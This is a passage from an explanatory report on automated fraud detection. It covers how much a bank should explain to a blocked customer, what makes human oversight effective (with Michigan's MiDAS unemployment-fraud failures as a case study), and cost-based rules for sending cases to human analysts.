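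That advice works less well for fraud. A borrower who cuts her debt by 15% is probably safer, because debt is part of the risk itself, so the lender loses nothing when she follows the hint. But the age of an account is only a sign of risk, and a money mule who waits 90 days is still a money mule. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

Criminals can also find a threshold by experiment. If the only unknown is an age limit between 1 and 365 days, they can find it with at most nine accounts by always testing the middle of the remaining range, because nine tests can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. If the bank sends a counterfactual letter, they need only one account. Keeping the number secret therefore forces an organised gang to use more accounts, but doesn't prevent it from finding the threshold. Secrecy gives more protection if the gang doesn't know which inputs matter,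 or if the bank changes its thresholds often.

A second reason for secrecy is legal. The US Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank that has reported a suspicious transaction to the authorities from telling anyone involved that it did so. EU money-laundering rules forbid a bank from telling a customer that it is analysing, or may analyse, her account for money laundering. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict access to personal data where necessary to detect crime.

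Neither reason justifies telling the customer nothing. A bank can tell her the facts it relied on, such as the opening date of her account, the payments in question and the phone she used, without revealing its detection rules, such as the 90-day limit, the weights and the combinations that raise a score. She is the person best able to say whether the facts are right, and she doesn't need the rules to notice a wrong date. Similarly, US rules on suspicious activity reports do not forbid a bank to disclose the underlying facts and transactions, provided nobody involved learns that a report exists.

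The separation is not always complete. "You received money from an account that a victim has reported" is a fact about the customer, and she may have an innocent explanation for it, but it would also warn a real money mule that the police may be investigating. A list of facts also reveals some of the inputs, and a gang with many accounts can compare letters to work out more of them.

How specific the bank's letter can be depends on who will read it. If a thief has taken over an account, a letter to the owner's verified address goes to the victim, so the bank can be specific. If the account holder is the suspect, the letter goes to the possible offender, but the bank can still ask her to confirm the opening date and other routine details without saying why.

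An organisation should not be the only judge of what it keeps secret, because it has an interest in hiding its mistakes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research finding that explanations produced after a decision fail when the two sides have opposing interests, partly because such explanations are ambiguous and easy to manipulate. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a partial remedy, because an authority or court sees the protected material even if the customer does not.

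### Whether consumers can use an explanation to find a mistake

The best evidence on what consumers do with explanations is the FCA's online experiment on credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, randomly gave 8,860 UK adults one of four kinds of explanation. Each participant judged the same five invented applications and earned money for correct answers. The algorithm had correctly accepted one application and correctly rejected another. It had wrongly rejected the other three:

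- **Wrong data.** The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
- **Overreliance.** The algorithm considered only past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000.
- **Missing factor.** The algorithm never took account of an income of £280,000.

The data explanation listed every input available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used it. The features explanation listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each. A third version combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule.

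| Explanation | Spotted wrong data | Spotted overreliance | Spotted missing factor | Correct over all five | Confident they could challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Features | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
| Combined | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| Combined, with rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic became more confident and less accurate. However, between 83% and 85% of them could name its most important input, compared with 67% of those who saw the data explanation. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the logic led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule, rather than whether the rule made sense. They did not design the experiment to test that idea, but it fits the finding that adding the exact rule cut detection of overreliance from 71% to 59%.

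The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. Anyone who accepted the one approval and challenged all four rejections would have scored 80% without reading anything. The results for each error are more informative, although each rests on a single invented case. Participants could compare the algorithm's data with a profile they had been told to treat as correct, which is easier than remembering when one opened an account. Belton and colleagues did not test counterfactuals. They gave every group some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much better any explanation is than none.

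The results are mildly encouraging for fraud detection. At least 92% of people in every group spotted the incorrect data, so a short list of the facts used may be enough to reveal such errors. Disclosing the exact rule, which fraud teams most want to protect, made people worse at finding all three errors. But people given the data explanation were best at finding faulty logic, and that explanation listed even inputs the algorithm had not used, which is more than most fraud teams would want to reveal.

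Britain has no specific rule on explaining AI decisions to financial customers. Belton and colleagues note that the FCA's general consumer rules require firms to meet customers' information needs and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work. Such a test should measure whether customers can find planted errors, as should tests for analysts.

### An explanation is not an appeal

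The car seller has two complaints. The first is that the opening date is wrong, which an employee can correct in a minute once she knows what the bank has on file. The second concerns the quick onward payment, which she did make, but for an innocent reason. Correcting her data won't help with that, because the model has no input for selling a car. She needs someone who will look at the sale contract and has the authority to lift the block.

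The law does not always provide both an explanation and an appeal. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons but not to reconsider. Article 86 grants a right to an explanation but no separate right of appeal. But *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The GDPR provides a right to contest some automated decisions, and M-25-21 requires US agencies to offer human review and appeal when appropriate.

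Before deployment, a reviewer should ask to see the actual letter a blocked customer will get. It should state the facts the organisation relied on, unless the law forbids it, and tell her what evidence would help, whom to contact, how soon that person must reply and how she can get money for rent and food in the meantime. If the organisation has to withhold some of its reasons, someone outside the team that made the decision should check the full file, because the customer can't answer an accusation she hasn't seen. The letter also has to reach her in time. Many of the people whom Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused of fraud did not get their notices in time.

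## What makes human oversight effective

A clear letter and a fair appeal help the car seller only after the bank has blocked her account. Human oversight is meant to prevent a mistaken block, or to end it before she has to complain. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. An organisation can employ such a person and still fail to prevent any mistaken blocks.

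### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The usual names for an overseer's position appear in ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

- A human **in the loop** must approve an output before it takes effect. The analyst who decides transfers in the review band is in the loop, as is the approver of a pull request.
- A human **on the loop** watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. An engineer who follows a coding agent's session and can interrupt it is on the loop.
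- A human **in command** decides whether and how the organisation uses the system. At a bank, this may be the head of fraud, who sets the thresholds and can switch the model off.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, suggest a human-on-the-loop approach to financial fraud detection because it does not slow operations. People monitor the system and intervene when needed, which works if someone can undo the harm in time. A supervisor who notices on Monday that the model has been blocking wages since Friday can release the money, but some customers will already have missed their rent.

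Oversight differs from accountability, which is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The official who signs off on a system's residual risk is accountable for it, even if she never sees a case. Oversight also differs from appeal, which starts only after a decision, and only if the affected person finds out about it and objects.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, and if she knows about that action, is able to carry it out and wants to. That gives four conditions:

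1. **Causal power.** The overseer can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her interventions would do.
3. **Self-control.** She can choose an action and follow through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
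4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so it is unfair to blame an overseer who lacks one of them. Overseers seem to feel the same way. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

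The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough. A reviewer can therefore use their definition to look for weaknesses, but not to determine whether oversight is effective enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the same aim. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it covers the four conditions unevenly.

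| Condition | What Article 14 says the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system |
| Epistemic access | Understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output |
| Self-control | Remain aware of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific |

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a maximum workload or restricts how managers may reward overseers.

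### An analyst with 40 seconds per case

Suppose a bank's analyst is allowed to override any score but has 40 seconds for each transfer, and her manager ranks the team by cases closed per hour. She seems to have causal power. Forty seconds is enough time to compare an address with past orders, and the online retailer's analysts took about that long per payment once they could see a score.

An analyst who decides 90 cases an hour has 40 seconds for each, which is not enough time to telephone a customer. A six-minute call would use up the time for nine cases. When only the customer can explain a payment, the analyst therefore lacks epistemic access, and her right to override is of little use because she has no grounds for using it. Her attention is also likely to suffer, as anyone's would, when she decides 630 cases in seven hours.

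Even if her intentions are good, the ranking gives her an incentive to act against them. If the bank also requires a written reason for every override but not for agreeing, agreeing is always quicker. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who expect to have to justify an override may avoid one even when it is right.

This analyst probably oversees easy cases adequately and hard cases poorly, yet the hard cases are the main reason for having her. The bank could stop ranking analysts by speed, or let her set a case aside without losing her place in the ranking. It could ask her for a short reason whichever way she decides. It could also hide the score until she has recorded her own view, which seems to reduce the score's influence on her judgment, although people like such systems less. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying, motivating work may encourage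 appropriate intentions but cannot guarantee them in someone with conflicting interests.

### The argument that requiring oversight can make matters worse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that improvements like these are enough. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. His argument runs as follows:

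1. Government algorithms can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
2. Many policies allow their use anyway, provided that a person oversees the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably provide that oversight. They accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and explanations do not solve the problem.
4. The faults that prompted the policy therefore remain.
5. The presence of a human reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.
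6. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the operators instead of the leaders and vendors who chose and designed the system.

For the fifth step, Green cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it can't change a sentence, and can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. For the sixth step, he describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

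The third step is the easiest to dispute. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that because oversight works in some settings and fails in others, the law should require organisations to test it. Green would largely agree, since he proposes that an agency publish its evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and the oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

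The fifth step depends on how the law treats the human reviewer. It fits OPM's position on federal hiring tools well, since an official's review removes the duty to test, but it fits the EU AI Act less well, since adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list. Even under the Act, a reviewer's presence may reassure the public more than it should.

Supporters of oversight can also reply that better training and design would make overseers more effective. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, but sees a basic mismatch in agencies buying algorithms because they predict better than staff, then asking the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. He adds that even a perfect overseer could not justify a system whose purpose is unjust, an objection that matters more for police surveillance than for stopping card theft.

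### What experiments show about overseers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the evidence, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The preregistered review pooled over 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments. The average gap was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If results follow a bell curve, an average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile among results from the better party alone.

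That comparison is strict, because a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person. This is consistent with Haag's finding that people with AI support outperform people without it. The more useful result for a reviewer is that combining people with AI improved performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better. If a bank's model judges a certain kind of payment better than its analysts do, letting them override it on those payments will probably lead to more mistakes. However, an overseer who adds a few small errors but stops one disastrous fault may be well worth having, and these averages would not show it.

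Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the analyst blocks an honest customer because the score is high, despite contrary evidence in the file. In an omission error, she misses a fraud because the system raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is partly rational to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. Green cites research showing that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so making reviewers aware of it, as Article 14 calls for, may not achieve much.

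The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the AI's recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The Commission's own summary concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Changing the AI did more. The fair version reduced gender bias, though it did not eliminate discrimination.

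These participants rejected nearly half of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but their rejections did not depend on whether the AI was biased. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Refusing one foreign applicant may look reasonable, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A person in command can ask for that comparison, which a person in the loop rarely sees.

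Experience with a bad system may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it and reading an explanation of how it worked.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to unemployment claimants in October 2013. It used fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, rather than machine learning. The fullest account of how it handled fraud is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants:

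1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and people's claims.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If she didn't reply, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
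5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. After that, the agency could take money from her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped reading the agency's messages because she no longer claimed benefits, so she did not answer a questionnaire in her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often applied an especially harmful rule that spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Averaging gives her $400 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Khadija Cole's notice stated that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences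 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a separate fault in importing data.

Staff could do any stage except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same logic trees as the automated system to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision and to require a manager's approval for the examiner to depart from it. Even that design would have made it harder for examiners to disagree with a recommendation than to accept it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

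Claimants could appeal through several levels up to the state courts, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency still took his tax refund six months later, before it reviewed his evidence and declared its findings void.

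### How often MiDAS was wrong

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a first state review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). A separate audit by the state Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8% of fraud findings on appeal (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The review was partial, and people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for the whole system.

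*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) has the fullest count, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

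The error rate was half as high with investigators, but they may have received different kinds of cases. Their error rate was still high, for a reason that more care would not have fixed. About halfway through the review of these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

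### The court cases and the conditions that failed

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan agreed in a federal settlement to suspend collection and review past findings, and later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, if they proved their allegations.

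The state settled that case for $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General announced final approval in January 2024 in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency estimated that computer errors had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, but Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that only those who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves were eligible.

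In the federal case against individual officials, by contrast, an appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity in 2023 because the four remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw).

No human was involved in the 40,195 fully automated cases. In the others, examiners lacked causal power. The software companies had argued that human examiners decided most of the five claimants' cases, but the district court found that this made little difference, because the logic trees required a fraud finding whenever someone failed to reply. An examiner who followed the agency's rules could not reach another result. Staff also lacked epistemic access, since they often had no weekly wage data and no evidence of intent.

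The agency's leaders were in command and had the power to stop the system, but they did so only after 22 months. Financial incentives may have contributed to the delay. Michigan Public reported that a state fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### Measuring oversight before and after deployment

An organisation chart would have shown examiners, managers and judges around MiDAS. A reviewer can learn more from four measurements.

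| Measurement | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted errors | Mix cases with known wrong outputs into ordinary work | Overseers miss most of them, or catch them only by rejecting nearly everything |
| Override rate and correctness | Compare overrides with later outcomes or an independent second decision | Almost no overrides, or many that are wrong |
| Time per case | Record every case, not just the average | Many approvals take less time than opening the file |
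| Authority to stop the system | Run an unannounced drill | Nobody on duty has the authority, or stopping takes days |

**Planted errors** are the most direct test of oversight, but small samples give imprecise results. If overseers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. The planted errors should include faults in the rules, because an examiner in Michigan might have corrected a mistyped wage and still approved the faulty averaging of wages.

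**The override rate** says little without the share of overrides that are correct. When there are only two possible decisions,

errors left = model's errors − correct overrides + wrong overrides

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and analysts override 100 of its decisions. If 60 overrides are correct and 40 are wrong, 100 − 60 + 40 = 80 errors remain. If only 30 are correct, 100 − 30 + 70 = 140 remain, more than the model makes alone. The override rate is 10% in both cases. If all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

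A high share of overrides can be correct without any skill if the model is often wrong. Someone who overturned MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings at random would have been right about 85% of the time. The reviewer should therefore also compare the share of correct overrides with the model's error rate, which is the share that random overriding would achieve.

Time per case is most informative when reviewers are also tested with planted errors. If an analyst who usually has 40 seconds per case catches far more of these errors when she has five minutes, the bank has evidence that its time target is too tight. If she does no better, she probably needs different information or training.

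A named person on every shift should have the **authority to stop** the system, with written criteria for when to use it. For example, one criterion could be that judges or senior investigators have reversed more than a fifth of a month's fraud findings. Shutdown drills should also cover decisions already under way, because switching off a fraud model does not release the accounts it has blocked. Someone must have the authority to release them too.

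## Which fraud cases should go to a person

Tests with planted errors measure how well analysts judge the cases they receive, but a bank must also decide which cases to send them. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 in the €900 transfer example were arbitrary. A bank can calculate better ones by comparing the expected costs of approving a payment, declining it, and paying an analyst to review it.

### The cost rule

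The calculation goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when an automatic classifier should refuse to decide. According to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the system should hand over a case when the expected loss from deciding it is at least the loss from handing it over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple version, in which either kind of mistake has a loss of 1 and handing over a case has a loss of *c*. The system then hands over every case whose probability of fraud is between *c* and 1 − *c*.

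In fraud detection, the two mistakes have different costs. Take a $100 payment with a probability *p* of being fraudulent. On the cost weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues used for the online retailer, a missed fraud costs $300 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $80. Suppose that a review costs $10 and the analyst never makes a mistake. The expected costs are

- approve automatically: 300*p*
- decline automatically: 80(1 − *p*)
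- review: 10

Reviewing a payment is cheaper than approving it when 300*p* > 10, which means *p* is above about 0.03. Reviewing is cheaper than declining when 80(1 − *p*) > 10, which means *p* is below about 0.88. If the analyst makes no mistakes, every payment between these thresholds should therefore go to review, which leaves out only the safest payments and the most obvious frauds.

The retailer's real analysts, when they could see the model's score, caught 49% of frauds and wrongly blocked 12% of honest payments. With those error rates, the expected cost of a review is

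10 + (0.51 × 300*p*) + (0.12 × 80(1 − *p*)) = 19.6 + 143.4*p*

Comparing this with the two automatic options gives the new thresholds:

- 19.6 + 143.4*p* < 300*p* when *p* > 19.6 / 156.6 ≈ 0.13
- 19.6 + 143.4*p* < 80 − 80*p* when *p* < 60.4 / 223.4 ≈ 0.27

The review band is now about a sixth as wide. A review saves at most $13, which happens when *p* is about 0.21 and the two automatic options cost the same.

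For any missed-fraud cost *M*, wrong-block cost *B*, review cost *c*, analyst recall *r* and share *f* of honest payments wrongly blocked, review pays when

(*c* + *fB*) / (*rM* + *fB*) < *p* < ((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *r*)*M*)

| Case | Review pays when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| $100 payment, perfect analyst | 0.03 and 0.88 |
| $100 payment, real analyst | 0.13 and 0.27 |
| $1,000 payment, real analyst | 0.07 and 0.31 |
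| $20 payment, real analyst | Never |
| $100 payment, real analyst, review costs $20 | 0.19 and 0.23 |

The review band should depend on the payment amount as well as the score, because a mistake costs more on a larger payment and a review does not. On these figures, reviewing a payment of less than about $43 costs more than it is expected to save, whatever the score.

This assumes the analyst's error rates are the same at every score. The retailer measured them mostly on payments with middling scores, so they are a poor guide to how she would judge a payment with a 2% or 95% chance of fraud. She may find blatant frauds much easier to recognise, in which case the band should extend to higher scores.

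### Queues and deadlines

The $10 covers the analyst's time but not the delay that reviewing one case causes for the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion price for reviewer time, equal to the extra waiting cost, across the whole queue, of using slightly more of that time. In the example, a busy hour that raises the full cost of a review from $10 to $20 narrows the band to between 0.19 and 0.23. If a review costs more than about $23, no $100 payment is worth reviewing. A bank with a fixed team can raise the congestion price until the number of cases fits the available hours, so that analysts review the payments where they save the most.

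Deadlines make a long queue more damaging. In Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and then must execute or refuse it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with a team of six analysts and assumed that a transfer goes through if nobody reviews it in time. When analyst hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired without a review. Scheduling the same hours to match when payments arrive cut this to 2%.

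The team also compared two rules for choosing cases. A fixed rule sent payments above one threshold to analysts and automatically blocked those above a higher one. A queue-aware rule blocked nothing automatically and sent fewer payments to analysts as the queue grew.

| Analysts | Victims' money lost, fixed rule | Victims' money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 12.1% | 22.1% |
| Three | 32.0% | 31.4% |

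With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule. A bank that sets its thresholds when fully staffed may therefore get much less protection from them during a holiday week. The exact losses matter less, because Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how fast and accurately analysts work, and every bank in the simulation followed the same rule.

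### Unreliable scores and tired analysts

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, so that, for example, about 20% of payments scored 0.20 are fraudulent. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system only estimates its confidence from data, as every fraud model does. If 20% of payments scored 0.10 are actually fraudulent, the bank approves them at an expected cost of $60 each when a review would cost $48.

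Extreme scores are the most dangerous. When Zeimarani and colleagues added heavy noise to their model, many payments got the maximum score. As a result, the fixed rule blocked about 423,000 honest transfers in 20 days and cost much more than approving every payment would have.

Analysts' error rates also depend on the mix of cases they see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes missed slightly more, because when each person is more likely than not to miss something, most of a group will probably miss it too. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, people missed fewer rare cases when 50% of the examples they got feedback on were positive,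 rather than 20%. However, they also raised more false alarms, which in fraud detection would mean flagging more honest customers.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Its 226 participants sorted images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half the images, but 62% when they made up 90%. The results may differ because the students knew the proportions in advance and the galaxy sorters did not. After a long run of identical answers, the sorters were more likely to switch to a wrong one, as if they expected a more even mix. Neither group consisted of fraud analysts, but both results suggest that error rates are not fixed. When a bank moves its thresholds, it changes the mix of cases in the queue and should measure its analysts' error rates again.

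### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every review as equally useful. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also predict whether the person is likely to get a particular case right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle a case. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer when

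highest probability the classifier gives any answer ≤ probability that the expert is right

Their method trains both parts together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The classifier can then specialise in cases that the expert finds hard. For example, if a bank's analysts judged hotel bookings well but gift cards poorly, the model could learn to handle gift cards.

On a set of small photographs, the method was right 96.3% of the time, versus 95.1% for a system that trained the classifier separately and compared confidence levels. But it sent 48% of the photographs to the expert, while the other system sent 21%. Few fraud teams could review more than twice as many cases for about one more correct answer in a hundred.

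Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, adapted the idea to a fraud team. Their system works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraud.
2. A second model estimates, for each analyst, the probability that she would judge this alert correctly. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst decided each case.
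3. An optimiser assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, to make the expected cost of errors as low as possible without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

The team tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts. It cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. The following results are for one of the six scenarios, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly refused applicant 0.057:

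| Who decides the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody (all refused) | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.40 |

Assigning the alerts at random accounted for more than half of the saving over refusing everyone. In another scenario, the new method beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, which could easily be chance. The second model in that scenario was worse than guessing at predicting when analysts would be right.

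The main weakness is that the analysts were simulated, with error rates that followed a formula. *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset for testing such methods, has 50 analysts and 300 test scenarios, but its analysts are synthetic too. Newer work relaxes some assumptions. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let an expert's accuracy change as her workload builds up, and report consistently better results than earlier methods. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to choose among several experts without extra training. A bank that wants to use either method should first test it on its own analysts' decisions.

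These methods can also make good analysts look bad. Alves and colleagues point out that the system may give the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases to allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

The cost rule has a serious moral problem, because the $80 for a wrongly blocked payment covers only the retailer's lost revenue. If a benefits agency counted only its own losses, a wrong refusal would cost it nothing and its cheapest policy would be to refuse every claim.

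One answer is to include the harm to the person in the price of a wrong block. If a wrong block counts as $800 instead of $80, the band for the $100 payment moves up to between 0.44 and 0.81, and the bank immediately approves many payments that it would otherwise have sent to an analyst or blocked automatically. Any threshold implies a price for a false accusation, though setting one explicitly may seem distasteful. For example, a bank without analysts that declines every payment with a fraud probability above 0.9 acts as if a wrong block were nine times as bad as a missed fraud.

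Setting a higher price on false accusations still allows a large enough saving to justify any number of them. Someone who thinks a probability alone is never a good enough reason to stop a person's income needs a fixed rule instead, such as "no benefit is stopped without a recorded human approval". This rules out automatic refusal, so there is no upper threshold. With the costs in the example, an analyst would review every case above 0.13.

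The limit can be expensive. At a fraud probability of 0.95, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of $4, while a review costs $156 if the analyst still misses half of all frauds. If she catches 95% of frauds this obvious, the review costs $25. An agency needs to know how accurate its staff are on high-scoring cases, and it needs enough staff to review them. At the online retailer, sending analysts the 3.2% of payments that the system declines automatically would add about a fifth to the review band.

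The rule also has to specify what happens while a case waits for review. If the agency suspends a benefit until an official can look at the case, a long queue means people go without money before anyone has approved the suspension. Payments should continue until an official decides, and that official must be free to reject the model's suggestion, which Michigan's examiners were not free to do.

Total cost also doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer of offensive tweets who was equally accurate whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. On its own, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. When a system used confidence levels to divide the work between the classifier and this reviewer, the gap grew to 45 points. An agency should therefore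 compare how often the whole process falsely accuses people in each group, because separate checks on the model and the staff could miss such a gap.

### Random review of automatic decisions

To set thresholds and prices, a bank needs to know how often its automatic decisions are wrong. Its ordinary records do not show this, especially for declined payments. Benefits agencies also learn little about their wrong approvals, because people who are overpaid have little reason to report it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that receives correct answers only for the cases it sends to experts, and only after those cases have waited in the queue.

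Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that such records alone cannot solve the problem. Without some assumption about how fast error rates can change, they are consistent with every current automatic decision being right and with every one being wrong.

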